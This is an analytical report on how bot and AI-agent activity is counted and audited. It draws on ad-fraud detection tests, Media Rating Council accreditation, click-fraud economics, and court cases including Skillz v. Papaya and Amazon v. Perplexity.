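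If a model classifies the sessions, the auditor has to test the model too. The Media Rating Council's July guidance suggests that customers ask what a service uses as ground truth, how it validates its models and how often it retrains them. Validating a model of agent activity would mean comparing its labels with labels from people who read the same sessions. Privacy rules may forbid people from reading the sessions, as they did when Anthropic classified its tool calls. The provider could ask some customers for permission, but those who agreed might use agents differently from other customers.

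Much of the advertising standard would transfer to agent counts with little change:

| Duty in advertising | Equivalent for an agent count | New rule needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data-quality office separate from sales | Keep it separate from investor relations and marketing too | No |
| Hold evidence for each detection rule | Hold evidence for each rule that identifies agents or orders | No |
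| Remove the company's own test traffic | Remove evaluations, demonstrations and staff use | No |
| Vet clients who may be probing the detector | Vet site owners who may be testing disguised agents | No, for outside counters |
| Treat a 5 percent error as material | Apply the threshold to agents, not to all traffic | Yes |
| Look back at least 14 days | Recalculate the whole published series | Yes |
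| Let buyers and sellers dispute a result | Let shops and publishers dispute it, even without an audited count | Yes |
| Report gross, net and total net | Also report how far people were involved | Yes |

Vetting matters most to companies that detect other companies' agents, such as Cloudflare. Anyone with a website can set up its free controls and see which agents get through, as Wang and colleagues did for research. Disguised agents are less of a problem for an AI provider counting its own agents, but it would still need to look for customers who run pointless tasks to inflate the total.

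The error threshold of 5 percent of all visits needs changing because agents are rare on most sites. On a site with 1,000,000 visits, 10,000 of them from agents, it allows 50,000 errors, so a detector could miss every agent and stay well below the limit. A threshold of 5 percent of the agent count would allow 500 errors, which would be much more useful.

A 14-day review suits an advertising campaign that ends in an invoice, but people use agent counts to follow growth over months or years. Suppose a provider improves its method in June and detects 20 percent more orders as a result. Unless it recalculates the earlier months, readers will mistake the increase for growth. The council's minimum standards already require companies to disclose and quantify the effect of material changes in method, so an auditor could ask the provider to run the old and new methods side by side for a month.

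The council has not yet decided what counts as human involvement, but an AI provider could publish useful figures in the meantime. The provider knows whether a customer approved an order before payment, so it could separately report approved orders, unapproved orders and those it could not classify. An outside company such as Forter would usually lack this information.

### Who could act as auditor and reviewer

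Accounting firms are the obvious candidates for the audits. They already test how measurement companies use machine learning, and they helped the council write its framework for evaluating AI. But the large firms also sell AI consulting, so the independence rule would have to cover any firm that has a commercial partnership with the provider. Audit firms would probably also need specialists who could read agent logs.

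The reviewers could be organisations that rely on the count, such as shops, publishers, advertisers and card networks. Statistical agencies would be useful members because they want an accurate figure and sell nothing that depends on it. AI providers would be excluded, as rating companies are under the council's rule.

Some reviewers would also be competitors. Amazon, for example, runs a store and sells advertising, and it has blocked Meta's agent. The council's current rules let a member with a vested interest take part in the discussion, which could give Amazon a detailed account of how Muse works. For agent counts, such a member should stay out of the meeting and not receive the report. A new body might also want an antitrust review like the one in 1964. When the council wrote a code of conduct in the 2000s for its members and the services it audits, it asked the Justice Department for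 another review.

Providers would need a reason to volunteer for accreditation. Buyers and sellers of advertising often require it in their contracts, but few contracts depend on how many orders an agent placed. That might change if publishers began to charge each time an agent used their articles.

AI companies have recently given outside evaluators more access, but to examine the safety of models rather than the accuracy of activity counts. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

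| | Media Rating Council audit | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accuracy and method of a metric | Model safety | Model safety |
| Access | Documents, code and data for the audit | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Decision only; the report is confidential | METR publishes its own reports | Assessors publish independently |
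| Company's control over publication | Must consent to the release of findings | May require narrow redactions, but has no veto | May redact confidential information and request delays |

The evaluators can tell the public far more than the council's accountants can. If METR found that a company had counted its own tests as customer orders, it could publish the finding, whereas the council's accountants would normally report it only to the members and the company. But the council has written standards, and its members vote on whether a product meets them, so a buyer gets a clear answer.

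Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot send them away. METR is a private organisation that is there by agreement.

Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could check whether they define a task, an order and an active agent the same way, which neither company can do alone. Both companies would first have to extend METR's work to activity counts, and METR would need access to customer records that a safety evaluation might not require.

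## What outside tests of accredited detectors found

The Media Rating Council's audit reports are confidential, so an advertiser who wants to know how often an accredited detector fails must either trust the council's decision or look for an outside test. A few outsiders have run such tests by taking visits they knew came from bots and checking how the detection companies had classified them.

### Shailin Dhar's fake website

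In 2016 Shailin Dhar, a consultant who studies ad fraud, bought a website that the exchanges had not flagged. He filled it with copied articles and ad slots, added code from several verification companies, and paid a disreputable seller to send it botnet traffic. The trade publication AdMonsters, in an account quoted by Adalytics, reported that one of the best-known companies caught only 14 percent of the bots and that the others did slightly better. In a 2017 write-up, Dhar named IAS and gave its result as 17 percent. When he told the seller, the seller replied that IAS had been lucky and usually caught about 5 percent.

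The seller had a reason to boast, since bots that pass filters sell for more. Dhar knew the visits were fake because he had ordered them for a site with no readers, but he tested only one site and one seller's bots. His figures estimate the share of those bots that a filter catches, not the amount of fraud left in an ordinary campaign. If such bots made up 2 percent of a campaign's impressions and the filter caught 17 percent of them, about 1.7 percent of the impressions would be fake and unflagged.

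### Crawlers that gave their names

Adalytics started with bots that openly identified themselves, which are simpler to detect than disguised botnets. Some of its clients were spending millions of dollars a year on bot avoidance, yet their records showed ads going to these bots. Some ads had gone to a crawler run by the verification company that the client was paying to keep bots away.

The March 2025 study used more than a petabyte of records from three crawlers, covering more than seven years and over two million websites. Every recorded visit came from a bot, so nobody could dispute whether an ad had reached a person.

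| Crawler | Purpose | How it presents itself | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Records how websites are built | Puts "PTST" in its user-agent string, which has been on the industry's bot list since 2013 | Google's data centres |
| A vendor that asked for anonymity | Crawls about seven million sites a month for harmless purposes | As an ordinary browser | Data centres, sometimes home connections |
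| URLScan.io | Opens web addresses that people suspect are malicious | Often as ordinary Chrome | Data centres, sometimes home connections |

The crawlers saved the code each page sent them, which let Adalytics trace the companies behind an ad. When a DSP wins an auction, the ad sends the DSP a notification from a recognisable web address. Some notifications contain encoded text listing the services charged to the campaign. On 16 June 2023, for instance, URLScan.io's crawler opened a page on msn.com and received a recruiting ad for the US Navy. The ad's decoded text included "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which suggests the Navy was paying to avoid bots like this crawler.

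Adalytics also examined a tool that IAS sells to publishers. When a page loads, the tool queries IAS's server about the visitor, and the server returns "fr=true" for invalid traffic or "fr=false" for valid traffic. The crawlers had recorded these responses. In a sample from more than 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024, IAS marked URLScan.io's crawler as valid 77 percent of the time. For HTTP Archive's crawler, which identifies itself as a bot, the rate was 17 percent in Adalytics' summary and 16 percent in its detailed results.

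These rates imply a sensitivity of about 83 percent for the declared crawler and 23 percent for URLScan.io's. The first figure is more surprising because searching for "PTST" in the user-agent string would have caught every visit. The failures were concentrated on certain sites. HTTP Archive's crawler visited the Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and IAS marked it as valid in 22 of those 32 months.

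The tool sometimes returned conflicting results for a single visit. During one visit to the Swiss site 20minuti.ch, the page queried IAS's server about the visitor 57 times, and the server returned "bot" 40 times and "valid" 17 times. Adalytics found no explanation in IAS's public documentation of how the company resolves such conflicts. The tool's error rate therefore depends on whether the tester counts results or visits, and on how the tester classifies a visit that received both results.

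Correctly identifying a bot did not always stop the ad. In April 2023, IAS identified URLScan.io's crawler as a bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but the crawler still received an ad for Air New Zealand. The ad's code listed a charge for IAS's service for avoiding suspicious activity.

Some publishers withheld ads from the declared bot themselves. Adalytics set an ordinary browser to send HTTP Archive's user-agent string and visited news sites. Reuters, the Wall Street Journal and several Arena Group sites did not show it ads, but the Washington Post, the New York Times and USA Today did. The Arena Group told Adalytics that bots made 25 to 30 percent of the visits to its sites, and sometimes more than 40 percent, and that showing them ads would betray its advertisers' trust. Refusing declared bots solves only part of the problem, since Reuters and the Journal also appear on Adalytics'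 list of sites that served ads to bots, presumably to crawlers that posed as ordinary browsers.

Adalytics made no claim about fault, intent or cause, and did not estimate how many ads went to bots overall. It also warned that an ad's code can be misleading, because the website an ad links to does not always belong to the company that paid for the ad. The records cover only bots, so they cannot show how often IAS's tool mistakes people for bots.

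The test of IAS was possible only because the company sent its verdict to the visitor's browser, where the crawler could save it. A fraud operator could read the same verdict and try disguises until it changed, a danger the Media Rating Council warns about.

### The Media Rating Council's reply

The Media Rating Council published its reply two weeks later, on 11 April. It did not deny that the ads had reached bots, but argued that Adalytics had expected accredited companies to do something accreditation does not require.

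| What Adalytics observed | The council's answer | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Ads reached a crawler on the industry's bot list | Accredited companies must remove that crawler from their counts after delivery; they need not block it beforehand | Whether the companies removed these particular impressions |
| Platforms that work with DoubleVerify or HUMAN Security served ads to bots | The platforms decide which warnings to check and whether to serve the ad | Which company let each ad through |
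| IAS's publisher tool marked bots as valid | The council had not accredited that tool or IAS's pre-bid detection | How IAS's accredited filter classified the same visits |
| Clients' invoices appeared to include ads served to bots | Audits do not cover billing | How much advertisers paid, and how much they got back |

The council also suggested that an innocent explanation might account for a large majority of Adalytics's examples. Companies may have marked the visits as invalid before the sale and let the ads run on purpose. The council gave no figures, however, and had not checked each example. Its auditors test whether a company applies the bot list to its live traffic, which gives reasonable assurance about the traffic as a whole but does not show what happened to a single ad, such as one of the Navy's. The council encouraged the detection companies to look up the examples and tell their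 clients, and perhaps the public, how they had classified them.

The point about IAS's tools is correct, but it would not reassure many buyers. IAS was accredited for filtering after delivery, and a publisher could easily have assumed that this covered the IAS tool on the publisher's pages. DoubleVerify's publisher tools and its Scibids targeting product, which also appear in the study, were not accredited either. The council said that IAS would submit its pre-bid detection for audit during 2025.

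The council's argument for caution about blocking is weakest for declared crawlers, because the council acknowledged that a DSP or SSP can apply the public lists itself with little risk. IAB Tech Lab's guidance for OpenRTB already recommends that both the exchange and the bidder filter known crawlers by user-agent string. The platforms therefore had no technical barrier to refusing HTTP Archive's crawler, and the Arena Group's sites did refuse it. The council does not audit how platforms decide to serve ads, so its accreditation gave buyers no assurance that platforms would refuse declared crawlers.

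The council also pointed out that Adalytics competes with companies it writes about, has never been audited, and had not asked the council about its rules before publishing. But it conceded that Adalytics's work had sometimes pushed it to seek more rigour and transparency from the companies it audits, and it planned to add some of the study's observations to its own tests.

The question that matters most to advertisers, whether they paid for bot impressions, remains unanswered. Adalytics' evidence that clients had paid for them came from private log files and invoices, while its published results use only public data, so readers can check the screenshots but not the claim about payment. The council knew that auditors had tested the counts, but it did not know what advertisers finally paid. An advertiser could find out for its own campaign by matching the DSP's log of each impression with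 the detection company's verdict on it and the invoice, including any later credits. Some advertisers cannot do this because they do not receive logs that detailed.

### In court and in Washington

DoubleVerify called the Adalytics study misleading and manufactured, IAS said it continuously evaluated its products, and HUMAN Security declined to comment because it had not seen the full report (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). DoubleVerify mainly objected that Adalytics had ignored filtering done after ads are delivered. In May 2025 it sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland for false advertising, defamation and related claims.

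Adalytics asked Judge Theodore Chuang to dismiss DoubleVerify's suit and described it as a large corporation's attempt to shut down protected criticism (MediaPost, *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*). It also argued that DoubleVerify did not dispute the central finding that ads from DoubleVerify's customers had reached bots (MediaPost, *Adalytics To Judge*).

On 27 April 2026 Chuang let most of the case go ahead, for reasons detailed in the blog post *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). DoubleVerify mainly alleges that Adalytics implied that its pre-bid service does not work and that customers routinely pay for bots, rather than that Adalytics' statements were literally false. It could hardly allege literal falsehood, because it claims only that the service stops 99 percent of general invalid traffic,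 which concedes that some bots get through.

DoubleVerify alleged that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots Adalytics had presented as ads from DoubleVerify's customers had no apparent connection to the company. It also said that it had found some of the cited impressions in its own records, and that it had detected all of those after delivery and either removed them from the billable count or flagged them for a refund. If the second claim is true, DoubleVerify's accredited filter worked on the examples it could trace. However, the company chose and checked those examples itself, and flagging an impression for a refund doesn't show that the refund was made.

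Adalytics' disclaimers did not protect it at this stage, because none specifically rejected the implication that DoubleVerify objects to. Adalytics had also sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Chuang declined to treat the study as protected scientific opinion, noting that the firm had published it on its own website rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. But he was sceptical of parts of DoubleVerify's case. The company argued that some of the ads might belong to customers who had not switched on its pre-bid service, but did not allege that many customers leave it off.

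The ruling did not decide whether the study was accurate, because at this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products to win its false advertising claim. Chuang dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, but DoubleVerify may refile a revised version.

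Screenshots alone could not settle the dispute, because there could be many of them even if the 99 percent claim were true. Suppose a declared crawler loads pages with a million ad slots for DoubleVerify's customers. If the pre-bid service stops 99 percent of the ads, the crawler still collects 10,000. To test the claim, a researcher would need to know how many ads the service had stopped as well as how many got through, and Adalytics did not estimate this.

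DoubleVerify's investors also sued the company and two of its officers, in a class action that the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates to 22 May 2025 and listed as ongoing that July.

In 2016 Senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer wrote to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about ad fraud. Campaigns & Elections' *Senators Call for More Digital Ad Oversight* reports that they asked how the agency could increase regulation of ad exchanges. Warner wrote again in 2018, asking the FTC to investigate whether major companies were wilfully blind to fraud. He sent a third letter on the day Adalytics published its study, asking whether IAS, DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security had claimed in their marketing that they could stop ads from reaching declared bots in real time, and whether they received the user-agent string during auctions (Sen. Warner's office, 2025). MediaPost's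 *Lawmaker Seeks Probe Of Ad-Fraud Verification Firms* reports that he asked for answers by 28 April.

The council's reply did not settle Warner's question about marketing. An accredited company can follow every counting rule and still give buyers the impression that its product keeps ads away from bots. The council audits how companies count, and misleading marketing is a matter for the FTC or a court.

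In September 2026 the ad exchange BidSwitch, owned by the advertising company Criteo, hired Adalytics as a research partner. Sellers on the exchange can ask for a free analysis of their ad space. Rijo notes that BidSwitch will review Adalytics' findings before passing them on, so an exchange that earns money from routing ads will decide which findings its sellers see.

### When a seller gains from fake clicks

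Neither the study nor the council's reply explains why a platform would serve an ad to a bot that identifies itself. One possible reason is carelessness, and another is that fake traffic costs the platform less than it costs the advertiser.

In 2006 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, suggested that the market would solve click fraud because advertisers would notice that some clicks were worthless and lower their bids. He called this "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Wilbur and Zhu worked out when that argument holds in *Click Fraud* (2009).

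In the basic model, one search engine sells one ad slot to two advertisers. The higher bidder gets the slot and pays the lower bidder's price for each click. The winner can also cap the number of clicks it will pay for, as advertisers do when they set a budget. Once the winner reaches its cap, the other advertiser takes over the slot and pays nothing for clicks.

Suppose the slot brings 100 genuine clicks a day, each worth $1.00 to both advertisers. Both bid $1.00, and the search engine earns $100. With 25 fake clicks added, 20 percent of the 125 clicks are fake. If both advertisers know this, they bid $0.80, and the search engine earns 125 × $0.80, which is still $100. Schmidt's argument holds in this case, because the lower price exactly offsets the fake clicks and the advertisers lose nothing.

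Advertisers rarely know how many clicks will be fake, though. Suppose instead that there are no fake clicks on three days out of four and 100 on the fourth. The average is still 25 a day, but nobody knows in advance which days will have them. The winner caps its spending at 100 clicks to protect itself. On a bad day only 50 of those are genuine, and the loser gets the other 50 genuine clicks for free. Losing is therefore worth $12.50 a day on average, while winning brings in $87.50 before costs. Each advertiser will pay at most the difference, $75, for the slot, so the search engine earns $25 less than it would without fraud.

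The result reverses if one advertiser values the slot far more than the other. Say a genuine click is worth $3.00 to the winner and $1.00 to its rival. Even on a bad day, when half the clicks are fake, the average click is worth $1.50 to the winner, so it does not cap its spending. The rival no longer has a chance at free clicks, and it bids up to 87.5 cents. The winner pays that price for an average of 125 clicks, and the search engine earns about $109 a day.

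| Fake clicks | Advertisers | Price per click | Search engine's average daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Similar | $1.00 | $100 |
| 25 every day, known in advance | Similar | $0.80 | $100 |
| 0 or 100, unpredictable | Similar | $0.75 | $75 |
| 0 or 100, unpredictable | One values the slot far more | $0.875 | $109 |

Wilbur and Zhu expect the last case for searches on a brand's own name, where the brand's owner has much more to gain than anyone else. Searches for generic terms attract closer competition, which gives the search engine a strong reason to fight fraud. Their model leaves out factors such as rival search engines that advertisers could switch to and the damage a scandal could do to a company's reputation. Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, modelled the problem differently and concluded that better filtering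 benefits the search engine as well as publishers and advertisers. Google's finance chief said in 2005 that click fraud might threaten the company's business model, and the following year Google paid $90 million to settle a lawsuit about it.

The two models disagree about how often a seller would tolerate fraud. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, uncertainty about the rate of fake clicks matters as well as the rate itself, but it does not hurt everyone. In the example, two similar advertisers together pay $75 for 100 genuine clicks when they have to guess how many clicks will be fake, and $100 when they know, so an accurate forecast would help the search engine and not them. An advertiser that values the slot far more than its rival would save about $9 a day with the forecast. Fraud operators would still collect their share in both cases. The published version of *Click Fraud* recommends that a neutral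 third party audit search engines' detection. The council's system does much the same for companies that volunteer, but most of the people who set the bids cannot see the detailed results.

Detection companies have mixed incentives. DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions, regardless of what it finds. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $117.6 million from checking impressions before purchase, $69.1 million from measuring ads that advertisers had bought directly, and $18.9 million from platforms and publishers (Rijo 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). About 9 percent of that quarter's revenue came from the platforms and publishers whose traffic it judges.

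IAS charges its pre-bid fees only on winning bids, according to a guide quoted by Adalytics. It therefore earns nothing when a DSP refuses an impression because of its warning, but it earns a fee when it misses a bot and the DSP buys the slot. This incentive to miss bots is probably weak, because an advertiser with a fixed budget will spend the money on another impression and pay the fee there. A detection company also loses customers if it becomes known for missing bots, and it may gain some if it raises an alarm about fraud. Outsiders will soon have less evidence about these incentives at DoubleVerify, which Nielsen's parent company expects to finish buying by early 2027. DoubleVerify will then stop publishing its accounts.

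### Who gains from a wrong count of agents

With AI agents, a company's interest in the count often depends on whether it collects money for each unit or pays it out. The same company can do both:

| Party | Would gain from a high count when it... | Would gain from a low count when it... |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Earns a commission on agents' orders or wants to impress investors | Pays publishers each time an agent uses an article |
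| Merchant | Wants better terms from a card network or AI provider | Owes commission on agents' orders or sells ads to human shoppers |
| Payment firm | Sells merchants a payment system made for agents | Has to explain fraud or disputes involving agents |
| Ad platform | Sells advertisers access to agents as an audience | Sells impressions that advertisers expect people to see |

An AI provider could therefore have reason to count orders generously and article views strictly. Suppose its agents use 5,000 articles and place 200 orders. If it pays publishers one cent per article, it saves $10 by classing 1,000 uses as background checks and not counting them. If merchants pay it $2 per order, it gains $40 by claiming 20 sales to people who only asked for advice and then bought the product themselves. Each decision might be defensible under some definition, so a reader would need both definitions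 to notice that both favour the provider.

A merchant has the opposite interest in the second count. It can look at how each order arrived and argue that the shopper would have bought anyway. The order count that the provider and the merchant agree on for billing is therefore more credible than either company's press release, because the merchant would have objected to an overcount and the provider to an undercount. The two could still agree on a wrong figure if neither could see how the purchase began, or if both wanted to announce impressive growth.

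Payment firms would mostly benefit if merchants expected agent shopping to become common soon, because merchants would then have a reason to install systems such as Visa's and Mastercard's. But labeling purchases as made by agents also creates a record that can embarrass a payment firm if many of those purchases end in disputes. The firm may prefer to count doubtful cases as ordinary online payments, where they would be hard to notice among a much larger number of transactions.

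An ad platform's incentive to detect agents depends on what advertisers will pay for. Advertisers now want to reach people, so the platform loses revenue each time a detector classes a page view as an agent's. If advertisers accepted DoubleVerify's proposed category of "trusted agents", a platform might earn as much from an agent as from a person, or more, and would want its detector to recognise agents readily. The number of agents detected could then jump even if the actual number stayed the same.

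Wilbur and Zhu's argument about known errors also applies to merchants that pay by the order. If a merchant will pay $5 for a genuine agent order and knows that 20 percent of the orders a provider reports are false, it can offer $4 for each reported order. For 1,000 genuine orders, the provider reports 1,250 and the merchant pays $5,000, the same total as if the provider had reported only the genuine ones.

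A merchant that knows the average error but cannot tell accurate providers from careless ones will underpay the accurate ones. Suppose two providers each bring 1,000 genuine orders, but one reports 1,000 and the other 1,250. The merchant would pay $5 for a genuine order. It knows that only 2,000 of the 2,250 reported orders are genuine, so it pays about $4.44 for each reported order. The accurate provider receives $4,444 and the careless one $5,556. An audit that identified the accurate provider would earn it another $556, so it has a commercial reason to volunteer for accreditation. The careless provider would lose the same amount and has a reason to avoid it.

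People who use agent counts but do not pay for agents cannot make up for errors by adjusting a price. An investor who believes an inflated count may lose money, while a statistical agency or a newspaper would publish the wrong number. All of these users can correct a total only if they know its error rate, and the company that publishes the total may be the only one able to measure that rate.

Outsiders could check some of these counts as Adalytics checked IAS, by sending known agents through shops and seeing whether they were classified correctly. They would need the classification of each test visit. Cloudflare and HUMAN Security can publish growth rates for agents without showing how they classified any particular visit, and a few thousand test purchases would be too few to notice in their totals. A company that counts agents could let approved researchers register test agents in advance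 and send them the classifications a month later, when the results would be less useful to anyone testing disguises. The researchers would have to withhold the exact dates and settings of the visits from the company so that it could not treat the test agents more carefully than the rest.

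## Using the count: billing, liability and disclosure

Advertisers have used counts of invalid or automated activity to get money back, prosecutors have used them to show what a fraud earned, and a games company has used them to win a judgment against a rival. Errors do less harm in billing than in criminal cases, because a search engine that misses fake clicks can credit the advertiser later, but a court can't give back time someone has spent in prison.

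### Credits for invalid clicks

Google's *About invalid clicks* (2006) describes much the same system of filters and later credits that the company uses today. Filtered clicks could still appear in an advertiser's own logs. An advertiser might therefore log 1,000 clicks and be correctly billed for 900, but it could not find out which 100 Google had removed.

Some advertisers believed they were still being billed for too many bad clicks. Lane's Gifts and Collectibles sued Google, Yahoo and other companies, accusing them of breaking their contracts and the implied duty of good faith, according to a law journal article by Hadjinian. Google agreed in 2006 to settle for $90 million, which covered legal fees and advertising credits. The settlement also let an outside expert examine Google's detection system, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’*.

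The expert, New York University professor Alexander Tuzhilin, visited Google three times and interviewed more than a dozen of its staff. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* was filed on 21 July 2006, according to a synopsis from NYU Stern, the university's business school. In it, Tuzhilin judged the company's efforts "reasonable" but found "no conceptual definition of invalid clicks that can be operationalized". He meant that Google's definitions depended on why somebody clicked, which software can't observe.

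Tuzhilin used the double-click to show how hard it is to separate valid clicks from invalid ones. If someone clicks twice on an ad within a quarter of a second, the second click can't reflect a new decision, so it is invalid. If the clicks are ten seconds apart, the person may have gone back for another look. Somebody has to choose a cut-off between the two, and the choice affects the advertiser's bill. Google charged for the second click of a double-click until March 2005, and Tuzhilin could not see why it had taken so long to stop.

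Google relied on detailed rules to identify invalid clicks. It kept them secret, as detection companies still do, so advertisers could not check their charges. Tuzhilin called this the "Fundamental Problem" of paying by the click and thought independent auditors would solve only part of it. Google and the advertisers also each had only part of the evidence. Google saw a visitor's searches and clicks but usually not whether the visitor bought anything, while advertisers saw the purchases but usually not the visitor's activity on Google.

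He also found that Google had never measured how often its filters were wrong. Staff told him that they could not collect an unbiased sample of valid and invalid clicks. Tuzhilin thought they could, though with difficulty, and researchers using nonsense ads later made a rough estimate from outside for about $1,000. Google offered indirect evidence instead:

- Only 2 to 3 percent of the clicks that a new filter flagged had escaped the existing filters.
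- Enquiries from advertisers had risen drastically since late 2004, but refunds had barely changed.
- Advertisers got nearly as many sales per dollar on partner sites, where fraud was more common, as on Google's own site.

None of this is strong evidence. A new filter may find little because few fake clicks remain, or because its designers looked for the same signs as before. Flat refunds could mean better filtering or a stricter refund policy. Tuzhilin rejected the second explanation because the investigators he had watched seemed careful, but wrote that, as a scientist, he found the evidence "simply not hard enough".

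He accepted Google's practice of fixing filters after an attack because the company could repair the damage with credits. He thought the same practice would be unacceptable where the harm was irreversible. Google also credited advertisers when its investigators could not decide whether clicks were valid. When it expelled a publisher, it credited advertisers for all the clicks on that publisher's site over a certain period.

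Credits are a poor measure of fraud because they can cover valid clicks too. If Google expelled a publisher after 10,000 clicks, 3,000 of them invalid, and refunded all 10,000, an estimate based on the refund would be more than three times the true number of invalid clicks. A publisher that charges AI companies for each article their agents use could be equally generous in settling disputes, but it would have to keep the credits separate from its published count of agents.

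### What prosecutors had to prove

Credits did not punish the people who made the fake traffic. The US indictment over Methbot and 3ve charged eight men. Police had arrested three by the time prosecutors announced the charges in November 2018, and the other five were at large. In May 2021 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, the leader of Methbot, of wire fraud and money laundering. The judge sentenced him that November to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million.

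The prosecutors needed evidence that the defendants had lied and that businesses had paid because of it, and the falsely registered IP addresses helped show the lie. They did not have to estimate how much of the world's advertising traffic was fake. The size of the loss still mattered at sentencing, because federal guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses.

Prosecution seems to have limited reach, since five defendants are absent and newer botnets have spread. It also requires a victim who lost money. Circular payments like those on x402 would be hard to prosecute as wire fraud unless an investor or customer had relied on the total. A shopper's agent that poses as a person to get past a shop's filter, then pays for its purchase, is even further from wire fraud.

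### Bots in place of players

Civil courts have recently dealt with bots that a company ran itself. Papaya Gaming makes mobile games, such as Solitaire Cash and Bubble Cash, in which people compete in tournaments for money. Its rival Skillz accused it of filling those tournaments with bots, and Papaya answered that it had never expressly promised human opponents. A New York court agreed that Skillz had identified no expressly false statement, but ruled that words such as "players" and "individuals" could imply that opponents were people, according to Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict*.

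On 23 April 2026 a jury found that Papaya had presented its games as fair contests of skill between real people while secretly using bots that manipulated the results. Papaya's own rules prohibited automated entries, according to Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* (2026). The jury awarded Skillz $420 million. *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that this was two-thirds of what Skillz had requested, and that the evidence of intentional false advertising was so "overwhelming" that the parties mostly argued about the money.

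On 28 July, Judge Denise Cote ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in profits it made through the deception. Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill-Based Isn't* (2026) explains that this is an alternative to the $420 million, and that Papaya also owes $10.1 million in legal fees. The summary of Law360's *Papaya Owes $719M, Atty Fees In Gaming False Ad Case* describes the sums as "on top of" the April verdict, but the judge had told the jury that Skillz could recover only once for any injury. The Israeli business site CTech reported after the ruling that Papaya was preparing a federal appeal.

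According to Skillz's account in GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming* (2026), Papaya had more than 13 million bot participants and about 11 million human ones between 2021 and 2024, and bots "won" about $4.7 billion of the $6.7 billion in prizes that it advertised. On these figures, bots made up about 54 percent of participants but took 70 percent of the prize money. They may have played more often, won more often, or both, but we can't tell which from the totals.

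Papaya had created the bots and its records could identify them, so nobody needed a detector to obtain these figures. Getting the records was harder. A player who lost a few dollars to a bot was unlikely to notice and had little reason to sue, but Skillz was losing customers and could use the court to demand evidence. Musk's dispute with Twitter might have led to a similar examination if it had gone to trial.

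Even accurate records could not determine the compensation, because Skillz's expert had to estimate what would have happened if Papaya had used no bots and advertised truthfully. Papaya objected to the expert's assumptions. The jury also gave an advisory figure of $652 million for what Papaya had saved by using bots instead of recruiting more human players. An online marketplace that described its own test agents as "customers" might face a similar claim from a competitor, though it could argue that a shop differs from a cash tournament.

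### Who is visiting Amazon?

Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity depended on the shopper's role in an agent's visit. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Before Comet's release, Amazon had warned that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

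On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whether or not the customers had given theirs.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. The judges thought the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The California claim failed with the federal one, but Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the decision left tort claims open. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026), and on 10 September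 the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

That was the latest ruling on the order, but the lawsuit continues. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, with a notice that unauthorised agents broke its Conditions of Use.

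Amazon thinks shops should be able to refuse shopping agents, just as restaurants should be able to refuse food delivery apps. It also complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute, civil liberties organisations that filed briefs in the Perplexity case, welcomed the August ruling. EFF argues that the user operates the browser, so Perplexity itself does not access Amazon.

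Following the ruling, an agent's visit could be classified as a visit by its principal. But the ruling interprets the word "access" in one law, so a statistical agency would still have to decide for itself how to classify these visits. The ruling also does not help Amazon count Comet's visits, because it does not require Comet to identify itself.

### Laws that make bots identify themselves

A legislature can require the disclosure that Perplexity declined to make. California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive that person into a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the act. The act defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, not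 the result of a person.

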